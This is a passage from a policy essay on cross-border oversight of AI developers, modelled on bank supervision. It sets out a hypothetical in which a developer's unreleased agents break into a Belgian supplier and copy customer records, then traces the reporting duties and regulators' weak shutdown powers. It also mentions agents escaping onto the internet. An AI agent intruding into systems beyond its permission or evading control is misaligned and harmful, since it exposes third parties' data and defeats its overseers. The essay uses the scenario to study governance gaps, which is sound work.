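Relations with China are at a much earlier stage. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps the White House had taken to set up an incident reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. A hotline lets one government warn another, but it doesn't let either side check what the other says. *Who Can Say No?* points out that even the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites in 1987. However, those inspectors could count missiles, and copying a model leaves nothing comparable for inspectors to count.

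### One incident and six possible reports

Suppose a California developer sells a model in Europe and uses a newer, unreleased model for its own research. On a Monday, its engineers discover that agents running on the newer model have broken into a Belgian software supplier and copied customer records. Nobody has been hurt. The supplier notices the break-in the same day. The reports would look roughly like this:

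| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Belgian cybersecurity authority | Tuesday | Applies only if EU cybersecurity rules cover the supplier |
| Supplier | Belgian data protection authority | Thursday | The supplier may not know that AI agents did it |
| Developer | EU AI Office | Saturday, if the developer has signed the EU's code of practice | The developer may argue that the duty doesn't cover a model it hasn't released in Europe |
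| Developer | California's emergency services office | 15 days | With nobody hurt, the incident may not count unless the agents deceived the developer |
| Developer | UK AI Security Institute | None in law | Depends on what they have agreed |
| US officials | EU and British officials | None in law | No counterpart to the duty in the Concordat |

Belgian authorities could therefore know about the break-in for days without knowing its cause, while the developer knew the cause and was still deciding whether it had to tell anyone. Nobody would be responsible for combining what each knew. If the same agents had also broken into a British company, British authorities might not learn that the cases were connected.

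The regulators' powers don't match the problem either. The AI Office could order the developer to withdraw the model it sells in Europe, but the agents are running on a different model in California, so the withdrawal would put pressure on the company without stopping them. California has jurisdiction over the company's computers, but its AI law doesn't give officials a general power to order a shutdown.

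The reporting problem would be fairly easy to fix. A developer could send one short report to every participating authority within 24 hours, before anyone settled whose legal definition applied. Home and host authorities could promise to pass on related reports just as quickly. The Bank of England's silence in 1990 is a good reason not to rely on the home authority alone. The US government might want to keep an incident secret if the incident revealed a valuable military capability, so hosts should also be able to ask the developer directly.

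Joint decisions would be harder. Under the EU's timetable for banks, a dispute could take five months to resolve, by which time a developer might have released its next model. A college of AI supervisors would need to agree in advance on a few emergency measures that any core member could start, such as suspending a model in its own market, and leave debate over longer restrictions until afterward.

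### What a host can withhold

A host country's main leverage over a developer is access to its customers. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue might earn a quarter of it in the EU. The largest ordinary fine under the AI Act would be $1.2 billion, while losing the EU market would cost the developer $10 billion a year in revenue. A country that supplied 1% of the revenue could threaten a loss of only $400 million a year, and the developer might leave. Smaller host countries would therefore do better to set common conditions.

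Withholding market access also hurts the host. European hospitals and businesses would lose a tool they depended on, perhaps while competitors elsewhere kept it, and the US government might retaliate. The Trump administration has already threatened tariffs over European rules on technology companies. A threat to withhold access is therefore most believable when the danger is serious or when the host asks for something modest.

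A host country could require foreign AI developers to maintain local safeguards, as host countries require foreign banks to hold local capital. For instance, the EU could require a developer to have someone in Europe with the authority and technical means to cut off its European service without asking headquarters. This would protect customers from a faulty product, but it would do nothing about agents that had escaped onto the internet. It also would not make the model safer, because a copy in Frankfurt has the same flaws as the original in California. A bank's subsidiary, by contrast, can be sound when its parent is not.

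Host supervisors of AI developers are weakest in overseeing training done abroad. The Basel standards give a home supervisor the right to information from a bank's foreign operations. AI hosts need information from the developer's foreign headquarters, because the most dangerous work may take place there, on models that no customer has seen. The EU AI Act covers part of the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. But this duty depends on the developer planning to put the model on the European market, so a company could avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use.

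The EU could make wider access a condition of selling there, much as the United States considers how a foreign bank is supervised at home before letting it open a branch. A developer that wanted European customers would have to show the AI Office its risk reports on internal models, including any safety-related parts withheld from the public version. This would be a large demand from a foreign government, and the developer might need the US government's permission to meet it.

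Even that does not work for downloadable weights. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, but it can't stop them from downloading the weights. The Commission can fine a developer that does business in Europe and press websites to remove the files, but copies elsewhere will keep working. As *Who Can Say No?* observes, once the weights are public there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside. Only the country where the developer trains the model can reliably examine it before release, and for many of the strongest open-weight models that country is China.
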